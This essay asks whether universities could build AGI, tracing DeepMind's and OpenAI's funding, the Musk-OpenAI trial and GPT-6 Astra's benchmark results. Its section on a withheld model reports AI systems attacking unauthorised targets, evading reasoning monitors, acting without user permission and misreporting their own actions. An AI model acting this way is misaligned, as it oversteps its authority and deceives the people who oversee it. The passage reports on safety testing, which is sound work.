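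Demis Hassabis said in *Demis Hassabis*, an interview for DeepMind's podcast, that academia was often slower than he wanted and that it was hard to build momentum there, even when the research was going well. He admired its willingness to work on long-term questions and wanted to combine this with the energy of a start-up. When he looked for money, potential investors seemed to think that research with no product and no date for success belonged in universities. They would have preferred him to spend another ten years in one and come back when the research had worked.

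Venture capitalists in Britain and the rest of Europe wanted about ten times their money within three to five years. Hassabis needed someone who would wait ten or even twenty years for a thousandfold return. A tenfold return in five years is 58% a year, whereas a thousandfold return in twenty years is only 41% a year, with a far greater risk of getting nothing. An investor who accepts the second offer probably wants AGI for its own sake. Hassabis concluded that he needed a billionaire who was interested in the subject and could afford to lose the money.

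Hassabis chose Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, whom he could meet at Thiel's conference on the future of AI. Hassabis and his partners spent about a year preparing. At the party after the conference, he talked to Thiel, a strong chess player, about why the bishop and the knight make chess such a good game. He didn't describe his company at all, but Thiel invited him to return the next day. According to Hodson's magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, which is based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel.

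Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, so Thiel did not have to wait twenty years for a return. The early investors made about fifty times their money in little more than three years, and Google replaced them as the long-term owner.

Hassabis did not have to sell DeepMind to Google. Hodson writes that the company had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for the research by designing games. But Google offered steady funding and a lot of computing power, and he believed he could get both without giving up control. The accounts for 2017 suggest that he was right about the money. DeepMind spent £200 million on staff that year and lost £282 million, or 141 times what it had raised at the start, even after charging its parent company's other businesses £54 million for its services. A games company would have needed an exceptional run of hits to cover that,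 and Hassabis had already closed one games studio after several failures.

Computing power mattered as well. In an email that OpenAI published, Sutskever estimated that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs from Google Brain, another Google laboratory, for AlphaGo, its first champion Go program. This was a competitor's guess, but it fits Hassabis's statement that AlphaGo would have been very difficult to build in a small academic laboratory.

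DeepMind's history is good evidence that an ambitious AI project could move faster outside a normal university department. It is weaker evidence about what a university could do if it tried something unusual, such as a large institute with its own engineers and twenty years of guaranteed funding, which nobody offered Hassabis. He has also wanted the last steps towards AGI to happen in an international organisation like CERN, so he does not seem to think a company is the best place for every stage. DeepMind also relied heavily on universities for the science behind its methods and for most of its researchers.

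### OpenAI and the big computer

OpenAI tried to operate without shareholders. When it launched in December 2015, backers including Musk, Sam Altman, Thiel and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had pledged $1 billion (*Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research*, 2015). In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company with no need to make a financial return.

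In February 2016 Sutskever still thought that ideas mattered more than computers. He told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that the best people would supply them. He wrote that large clusters of computers were well worth having but less important.

By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind. A laboratory can use a large cluster either to run many small experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly. Until recently, he said, only the first had been practical, because researchers could not train a single network efficiently on hundreds of chips. Google could test more ideas than a university, but it could not train a much larger network in the same time. Sutskever thought testing more ideas was a minor advantage, so an academic laboratory could still compete. Then several groups learned to combine hundreds of chips, and a laboratory could run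 one experiment a hundred times larger than before in about the same time. He attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly.

The next month he added that breakthroughs in AI had usually come from models that took seven to ten days to train. He argued that people forget too much of what they were thinking if a run takes longer, and choose a bigger model if it takes less time. By this rule, a laboratory can only make discoveries using models it can train in about ten days. Ten days on 256 chips is as much work as one chip does in seven years. Even GPT-3 is too big under this rule for the university with 300 H100s, which would need about a month to train it.

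The ten-day limit has not held for final training runs. Arcee's took 33 days, and DeepSeek-V3's took nearly two months. The limit may still apply to the experiments researchers use to choose between ideas. Sutskever's other forecasts from that summer are also a reason for some caution. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and thought the way to AGI was to have programs compete against one another in simulated worlds. OpenAI did need far more computing power, as he predicted, but its later success came mainly from language models instead.

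OpenAI's program beat top professionals at a one-against-one version of Dota 2 in August 2017. That night Musk called the result "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman testified that Musk had immediately said they needed to find much more capital. Sutskever also traced the talks about a for-profit company to this victory. "You need a big computer," he told the jury, explaining that the brain is one, with a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion connections between them (O'Brien 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*).

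The comparison with the brain is loose, since nobody knows how much computing each connection is equivalent to. The founders' plans were more concrete. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which he thought would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. He believed AGI would eventually take less than $10 billion in hardware. He also planned to increase the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020. Six months after Sutskever made this plan, Brockman proposed 300 people by the end of 2019 and 900 by the end of 2020.

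Donations were coming in far more slowly than that. Musk gave $38 million in all. In Brockman's notes from November 2017, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk complained that he was supplying 70% of the cash and that other people named on the website had given nothing. If the 70% refers to his $38 million, donors, including him, had paid about $54 million, roughly a twentieth of the pledge. Musk predicted that donors would "run to the hills" if they heard the figure of $10 billion.

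In January 2018, after talking to potential backers, Brockman reported some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". The company found its structure the following year:

| Year | Structure | Source of money |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Non-profit | Donations, with $1 billion pledged |
| 2019 | For-profit subsidiary with a limit on investors' returns, under the non-profit | Investors, including $13 billion from Microsoft by 2023 |
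| 2025 | Public benefit corporation, with the non-profit as a shareholder and formally in control | Investors and customers |

Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, the first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. A public benefit corporation has no such limit. It is mostly like any other for-profit company, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with the shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held a stake worth about $130 billion in January 2026.

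Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that most people at Microsoft doubted OpenAI's claims when Microsoft first invested in it. Microsoft still paid for giant data centres. It hoped to catch up with Google, which gave it a reason to take a risk that few donors would take.

### Could the non-profit have carried on?

OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, far more than a non-profit could raise. In December 2018 Musk told the others that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they should raise billions a year immediately or give up.

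But the need for money was less urgent than this suggests. Brockman wrote in his notes in November 2017 that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and that more money would not have made it go faster at that moment. In December 2018 Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. Altman had a reason to sound confident, because Musk was a former donor who already doubted OpenAI's prospects. Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* gives a bleaker account, in which Musk's payments stopped after he left and the non-profit could not afford to train models on supercomputers. Still, Altman's estimate suggests that the founders were preparing for a shortage rather than already in one.

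Judging by what OpenAI's later models cost, a non-profit could plausibly have discovered how to build systems like these, but it would have struggled to stay among the leaders for long. An outside estimate from 2020 put the cost of renting the computers for GPT-3's final training run at under $5 million, which donors could easily have covered. In 2023 Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. If donors had paid the whole $1 billion they pledged, the non-profit could probably have built GPT-4 too, though experiments and salaries would have used up much of the rest. It would then have had to pay for models that cost several times as much, and for serving a product with hundreds of millions of users.

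### Need, control or personal gain

Musk's lawyers, by contrast, told the jury that Altman and Brockman had used an early donor's money to start a charity and then turned it into a business that made its insiders rich.

Some of the strongest evidence for this comes from the founders. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk and Altman that they had wrongly let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions during the negotiations. An August 2017 document, apparently by Brockman, includes the question "What will take me to $1B?", according to PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*. In November, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever truly wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a social purpose. He also wrote that they could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because that would be "a lie" if they set up a b-corp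 three months later.

They profited greatly from the change. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Sutskever, who left in 2024, put his at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Former OpenAI executive Sutskever discloses nearly $7 billion stake in AI firm* (2026). That stake gave him a financial interest in the outcome when he testified that OpenAI had needed "a lot of dollars".

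Control mattered at least as much in the 2017 talks. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, the founders considered a for-profit subsidiary in which Musk would hold most of the shares and appoint four of twelve directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have one seat each. Musk told the jury that he expected new investors to dilute his share quickly. Sutskever and Brockman feared that he would keep absolute power over AGI, and the talks collapsed. Musk then proposed that OpenAI join Tesla, his car company, and resigned from the board in February 2018 after the others refused. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

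OpenAI replies that Musk himself wanted a for-profit company, and that Brockman and Sutskever would have stayed with the non-profit if it could have raised enough. Brockman's list of options from that November partly supports this. He listed a for-profit company with suitable controls first and "non-profit w/ lots of funding" second. OpenAI selected these documents while defending itself in court, so they probably show it in a favourable light, but they are awkward enough in places to be believable.

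OpenAI may really have needed the capital, even though its founders also wanted to get rich. Musk would have gained nothing by exaggerating the need in December 2018, when he no longer had a role at OpenAI and thought it would fail. Shares also gave OpenAI something to offer the researchers it was losing over pay, so personal gain was partly a way to get the people it needed. But the record suggests that the prospect of billions of dollars gave the founders less reason to look for a way to stay a non-profit.

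The court did not choose between these accounts. The trial opened on 27 April 2026, and on 18 May a nine-person advisory jury found, after about two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not settle whether a non-profit could have built what OpenAI built. Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled it, since the dispute was about what the founders had promised a donor, and a finding that they broke the promise would not show whether they had the money to keep it.

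### What a company laboratory gives up

Hassabis said on the podcast that DeepMind had always published everything it did, but researchers there told Hodson that they had to get through layers of internal approval before they could submit a paper. DeepMind has since become more secretive. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that it had introduced a six-month embargo on papers about strategically important work on generative AI. OpenAI had already withheld the size and design of GPT-4 in 2023.

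Secrecy makes an advantage last longer, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes and adding improvements. Many academics also dislike it. The industry researchers in Work's dissertation all still cared about publishing, and companies used the freedom to publish to attract them. A university that let its staff publish openly could therefore recruit some people who would otherwise join a company, if it had interesting enough machines.

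Owners can also change their minds. One researcher in the dissertation belonged to a company group full of machine-learning "superstars", which worked for some time with little interference before the company laid off the whole group. Another returned to a university after their employer turned towards outside clients and shorter projects. According to one of Hodson's sources, DeepMind's founders tried to prevent this by negotiating an agreement that gave an ethics board control over any AGI they built. Even so, in late 2018 Google decided to move DeepMind's hospital work, which the founders also cared about, into a new Google health division.

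Safety research can suffer in the same way. Sutskever helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on keeping future, more powerful models under human control. He testified that the team had been doing the company's most important long-term work, according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever stands by his role in Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2026). OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, shortly after he left. Losing such a team is a serious setback for a group that wants an AGI to stay within the limits people set.

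Product pressure also has advantages. Millions of customers will find failures that a laboratory would never think to test for, and they will quickly abandon a model that does well on exams but badly at work. Without customers, a university might build something brilliant and take years to find out that nobody can use it.

### Starting again with research

Several leading scientists have left large companies to start labs like the early DeepMind, but with far more money. The table lists some of the best-known examples and what they had produced by early 2026.

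| Start-up | Founder and previous employer | Money raised | Results by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Sutskever, from OpenAI | $3 billion by April 2025 | No product |
| World Labs (2024) | Fei-Fei Li, from Stanford | $230 million by September 2024 | Marble, which generates three-dimensional scenes |
| Thinking Machines Lab (2025) | Mira Murati, from OpenAI | $2 billion in July 2025 | Tinker, a service for adapting open-weight models |
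| AMI Labs (2026) | LeCun, from Meta | About $1 billion in March 2026 | None yet |

Investors have become more willing to fund research without a product. DeepMind's founders spent a year preparing to meet one billionaire and raised £2 million. Safe Superintelligence raised about a thousand times as much in its first year, with only a few dozen staff and a promise to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

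Sutskever defended this plan in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He argued that larger companies spend much of their computing power on serving customers and divide the rest among many projects, so their advantage in computing power for research is smaller than it looks. He also said that AI was returning to an age of research in which ideas would matter more than scale. He had held a similar view in February 2016, before the discovery that led OpenAI to seek billions of dollars.

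He may be right this time, but his company can still afford to test its ideas on a scale no university can. Its $3 billion would pay for about four training runs the size of Grok 4's, if it spent the money on nothing else. He also has a reason to play down the advantage of rivals who can pay for many more.

These start-ups have also had trouble keeping people. Daniel Gross, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence and was its first chief executive, left for Meta in 2025. Thinking Machines lost one co-founder to Meta that October and two more to OpenAI in January 2026. A team of famous researchers can lose its leaders to a richer employer as easily as a university can, and their departure will affect a small team more.

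None of the four had produced anything close to a general intelligence by early 2026, but most were less than two years old, which is too soon to judge a research project. DeepMind took more than five years to build the version of AlphaGo that beat a world-class champion. Universities may have more reason to worry about where the founders chose to work than about their results so far. Li is a professor at Stanford and LeCun at New York University, but both went to investors to pay for their most ambitious work.

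## Have company labs already done it?

The founders of these start-ups are betting that general intelligence still needs new research. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks his company may already have built it. On 3 September 2026 he ended a press briefing on a new model, GPT-6 Astra, by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". If he is right, a company lab has shown that general intelligence can be built on purpose, and a university could at best be the second to build it.

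### The claim and the replies

Brockman's comments were more cautious than his slogan. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, perhaps to this model. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes another account of the briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

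As Bauschard (2026) argues in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, this is a claim about how people will later see the period, so no test result can refute it now. It also commits OpenAI to very little. The company once had a contract clause that depended on reaching AGI, but Brockman acknowledged that the clause no longer exists and described AGI as more of a mission.

A few days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" but did not define it. Altman had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

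ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test behind Astra's most famous score, called the model meaningful progress in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. In *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*, Ramón López de Mántaras, a pioneer of AI research in Spain, called the talk of an AGI era a marketing strategy to attract investors.

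The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. But in a longer comment, which the forum user gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus called the model pretty impressive and probably a genuine advance.

The AGI Society, which organises the conference series that included AGI-09, gave the most careful assessment. According to the news site Diario TI, it concluded that the published evidence does not yet support the claim. It separated direct tests of Astra from results of earlier models, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. Astra may still have abilities that nobody has tested, so the society's conclusion is weaker than Walsh's.

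Several of these people stand to gain or lose from the answer. Brockman holds a large stake in OpenAI, Huang's company sells the chips, and Marcus has a bet on ten requirements for AGI. The test results are a better guide than any of their opinions.

OpenAI has since released a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It came out on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). By OpenAI's figures, it scored 5.2 points more than the September model on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises "a new standard for professional work", a more modest claim than Brockman's.

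Altman's claims have become bolder. 24 Канал's *Сем Альтман переконаний, що штучний інтелект перевершив найрозумніших учених світу* reports that by early November he was saying AI had gone, within the year, from mostly less clever than the smartest scientists to mostly cleverer. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that on 1 December he said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Neither statement includes a test that could prove it wrong.

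### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things and watching what happens, and then plan a way to win. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of them. It also counted their actions, to measure how efficiently a player learns as well as whether the player wins. A score of 100% means winning every game as efficiently as people do.

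Astra scored 62.7% with one harness, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed. It also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long sessions so that they still fit.

Developers can also set how much reasoning the model does before it acts. ARC Prize tried six settings with each harness.

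| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's score depends heavily on reasoning effort with the Standard harness, but hardly at all with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. So Astra can evidently work out the games, and it probably scores lower with the Standard harness mostly because it loses its train of thought.

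It's debatable whether that should count against it. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. Bauschard replies that people rely on notebooks and calculators too. He has a point, because a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. The adapter's result is therefore a fair measure of what Astra can do as OpenAI sells it, if customers get the same memory features. OpenAI says the settings it changed match real use better and do not target this test.

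On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times the 7.8% of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and about twice the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Many reports, including TNW's, compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but this overstates Astra's lead because the 99.9% came from a different harness.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports another discrepancy. A draft that OpenAI gave journalists before the launch listed 98.6%, but the published page had 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers saw such changes as a sign that companies rerun tests under slightly different conditions until they get the best score. This case may have a simpler explanation. In ARC Prize's table, 98.6% is the result at maximum effort and 99.9% is the best of the six results, and OpenAI says in a footnote that it reports its highest score at any effort level. This makes little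 difference to a score near 100%, but it can make a model look better than it is on tests where the results vary more.

Astra's efficiency is harder to dismiss. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

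The games still cover a small part of intelligence. They have fixed rules and definite goals, and each one ends. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said the main remaining gap is invention, which the next version of the test is meant to measure. Astra can find the goal of a game that somebody else designed, but that is no evidence that it could invent a good game itself.

### Mathematics without a set answer

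FrontierMath Tier 4 tests the other end of the range, with problems that research mathematicians wrote to be hard for specialists. Each has a definite answer that a computer can check. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 97.6% for Astra, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI, which runs the test, had corrected the problems in June 2026, so the 5% and the 97.6% come from different versions. Even so, the increase is large enough to leave little doubt that the models improved.

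A test can't measure much further progress once several models solve nearly all of its problems. It also leaves out a large part of research, because someone else has chosen the problems and knows they have answers.

OpenAI gave two examples of work on problems without a known answer, both about prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and Astra then helped reduce it to 186. The model also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes by changing a term that had stood for more than 80 years. Both results are new mathematics, but they strengthen known theorems. OpenAI says only that Astra "helped" with the first, so outsiders can't easily tell who contributed the main idea.

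OpenAI later claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and published hundreds of other manuscripts from the same model. According to 24 Канал, one researcher accused the company of using his work unfairly, and others complained that the explanations were so tangled that they could take years to check and understand. If even a few of the major results hold up, they will be better evidence of invention than anything in the Astra launch.

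### How long can it work alone?

Most paid work takes longer than a puzzle. METR, the research non-profit, gives experts and models the same tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security. It records how long the experts take and fits a curve to each model's success rate,

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the expert's time and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The constant *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

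An opinion column in Infobae gives METR's May 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model METR could then measure with confidence. The model had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.6. If the curve keeps the same shape, the model would reach 95% success only on tasks that take an expert about five minutes, and 99% on tasks of about twenty seconds. These estimates extrapolate a long way, and a few faulty tasks could distort the tail of the curve. But a 12-hour horizon at 50% success does not show that the model is reliable enough for an employer who needs work to be right nearly every time.

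METR's tasks have since become too easy to measure the best models reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. If only a few tasks are that hard, the result on one or two can shift the estimate by many hours. Testing Astra on these tasks would mostly show that METR needs harder ones.

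OpenAI's own staff provide some evidence from real work. By October 2026, the company's agents completed 46% of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. On the curve above, the older Opus 4.6 would succeed about 70% of the time on a three-hour task. The difference probably arises because real assignments are vaguer than tests and the people who give them are harder to satisfy.

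Researchers also complained that seemingly finished work could contain serious mistakes. The improvement since March is large, although OpenAI warns that some of it may come from people handing over different tasks.

### Is the work worth having?

OpenAI has a test, GDPval, that comes close to measuring AGI as the company defines it. Models and experienced professionals from 44 occupations do the same tasks, and judges compare the results without knowing which is which. The Infobae column reports that GPT-4o won or tied 12.4% of the comparisons, and that GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025. This is strong evidence that models can do a great deal of office work when given complete, well-specified assignments. But the score counts ties as successes, which favors the model, and finding out what the client really wants is often the hardest part of the job.

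The table in OpenAI's announcement of Astra has no score for GDPval, one of the company's own tests of economic work, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* pointed out. The independent firm Artificial Analysis ran its version of GDPval and ranked Astra well below GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Live Science. Astra also did worse than Sol in tests of customer service, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

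OpenAI itself published the scores on the firm's overall index, which were 61.2 for Astra, 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1. If Astra's general ability makes it an AGI, Fable 5.1 would seem to be one too, yet Anthropic released that model two days earlier without announcing a new era. Astra was far ahead of its predecessor in some areas and level or behind in others, and Hassabis objects to this kind of unevenness. The November model has apparently reversed some of the declines. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports a 6.2% gain on GDPval with 22% fewer output tokens.

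AI's results in actual businesses are less impressive than its test results. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. At the top of that range, programmers do 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or about twice as much per release. Some of the extra code is probably waste. People also have to decide what software to build, review it and persuade others to use it, and faster coding doesn't by itself speed up that work.

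McKinsey (2026) found a similar gap in *The state of AI in 2026*. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profit before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

Both studies came out before Astra, and neither proves that the models are useless. Competition can pass the benefits of a new technology to customers and leave profits unchanged. Large companies also take years to reorganise, as they did with electricity and computers. Businesses keep paying AI companies tens of billions of dollars a year, so they probably get something useful in return. Still, a machine that outperformed people at most valuable work should soon produce a clear increase in finished products, but so far the clearest increase has been in activity.

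### A model that OpenAI would not release

A useful machine must also stay within the limits people set. Leading models broke into outside computer systems several times in 2026 while companies were testing them. OpenAI therefore built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible security task and checks whether it attacks anything other than the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked other targets in 48% of cases, and Astra did in none.

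That is a great improvement, but a perfect score is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a model fails with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably plausible. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be 1%, and a company that gave such a model 1,000 tasks a day could expect ten failures a day. Real tasks also differ from the trials. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

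Astra still caused unintended harm 2.4% of the time on computer tasks that OpenAI had chosen because they tend to provoke misbehavior, down from 22% for Sol. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that told the model to evade monitoring. The company took this seriously because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to catch misbehavior.

OpenAI then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to the Infobae column, Saachi Jain, who runs OpenAI's safety systems, said the model sometimes went ahead without the user's permission and did not always report accurately what it had done.

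The decision is to OpenAI's credit and is some of the best evidence of how far the company has got. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the model and evidently thought it capable enough, but the model wasn't fit for use by OpenAI's own standard. The same methods had produced a well-behaved Astra a month earlier, so good behaviour in one version does not guarantee it in the next.

### Definition by definition

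Whether Astra is an AGI depends on the definition, but some answers are still better than others. The table lists the easiest definitions to meet first.

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can try any problem it can represent (from Wang's list) | Yes | Earlier chatbots could too |
| "Emerging AGI" on DeepMind's grid | Yes | The grid put ChatGPT at this level in 2023 |
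| Forrester's "competent AGI" | Yes, according to Forrester | It requires only close supervision and work within one domain |
| "Competent AGI" on DeepMind's grid | Cannot be judged | The grid has no agreed set of tasks |
| Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties | Cannot be judged | It needs private tests and a comparison with a sample of adults |
| "Generally smarter than humans" (OpenAI's web page) | Cannot be judged | It does not specify which humans, or smarter at what |
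| ARC Prize: learns any skill a human can, as efficiently | Not shown | The games test only a few skills |
| *A Definition of AGI*: matches a well-educated adult in ten domains | Probably not | Long-term memory |
| OpenAI's Charter: highly autonomous, better at most valuable work | No, on present evidence | Autonomy |
| Hassabis: every capability of the human mind | No | Consistency, continual learning and physical skill |
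| Can solve every problem a computer could in principle | No | No real machine can |

Forrester, a research company, deserves credit for publishing its criteria in August 2025, a year before anyone could have tailored them to Astra. Forrester requires a system to build tools, teach itself and collaborate. During the ARC games, Astra wrote its own software libraries, which goes beyond what Forrester expected at this stage. It also taught itself the rules, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Forrester calls collaboration the weak point. However, Forrester's first stage requires effective work in a specific domain under close supervision, and many people would call a system that does this a good assistant rather than a general intelligence.

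Forrester complains that critics keep moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. This is partly fair. Marcus helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which sets the standard at the abilities of one well-educated adult. But when he answered Huang, he used the ten requirements in his bet, and Forrester thinks several of those go beyond any ordinary person. Astra doesn't clearly meet the paper's easier standard either. The paper tests ten domains, drawn from a psychological theory of human abilities, and gives each a tenth of the marks. GPT-5 got nothing for one of them, storing long-term memories, and a model with the same gap could score at most 90%. Astra can keep notes and search its earlier sessions, but as the Infobae column points out, storing files is different from learning from experience. An accountant who has worked at a firm for a year knows things about it that never went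 into a file.

The Charter matters most for Brockman's claim because OpenAI set that standard for itself. GDPval suggests that models now match or beat professionals at many well-specified tasks, and someone could argue that office tasks like these make up most valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that deciding which work is economically valuable is itself a value judgement. But the Charter's definition also requires systems to be "highly autonomous", and OpenAI's systems don't meet that requirement, whichever jobs count as valuable. Its agents needed help with more than half of the two-to-four-hour assignments that its own researchers gave them, and the company held back a model because it acted without permission.

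Astra falls further short of Hassabis's definition. The prime-number results are a small step towards the original discoveries he wants, but nothing published shows that Astra could work out general relativity from the physics of 1910. A month after the launch, Hassabis still thought AGI was years away.

An AGI, in the plainest sense, can do most of the cognitive work people do. Astra and its rivals can probably do most of the separate tasks in that work, if someone else chooses them, describes them well and checks the results. They can't yet do most of the jobs, because a job also requires someone to learn over months, notice what needs doing and be trusted to work alone. This is not yet what Brockman's company promised to build, but he could fairly say that doing most of the tasks is an enormous achievement, and that no university or government project came near it in the seventy years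 since the Dartmouth workshop.

### Which sense of "deliberately" fits?

Astra counts as deliberate because AGI is OpenAI's stated goal and the company trained the model in its largest run ever. Axios reports that the run used more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, about twenty times as many as the University of Texas at Austin owns.

The stronger sense of "on purpose" requires the builders to know the steps in advance, and the evidence that they did is mixed. OpenAI's announcement credits "years of research and big bets", which suggests that the company was unsure of the outcome. The researchers presumably did not plan for Astra to rank below its cheaper predecessor on office work.

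People did supply the ideas, however. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes an OpenAI report in which the pretraining researchers credited every central idea behind Astra to a person, while models helped carry the ideas out. Some researchers said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These are the recollections of people inside the company, but they describe deliberate work.

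Astra's behaviour in the ARC games shows how much the builders still leave to training. To keep track of a game, the model developed a compact notation, similar to algebra, for objects, rules and planned moves. ARC Prize had not asked for this. Marcus found it vindicating, because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. McCarthy would have been pleased too, although he expected people to write the symbols. If OpenAI did not set out to teach the notation, Astra reached one of McCarthy's steps through training, a method he did not use.

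The third sense requires control over the result, and GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest evidence that OpenAI lacks that control. The company knew what behaviour it wanted and trained for it, but got something else. It was able to discover this by testing, hold the model back and release a different one seven weeks later. This is more like breeding plants than engineering a bridge. A breeder can choose a goal, improve the crop for years and throw out the bad plants, but has to grow each one to see how it turns out.

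## Could public money give universities the means?

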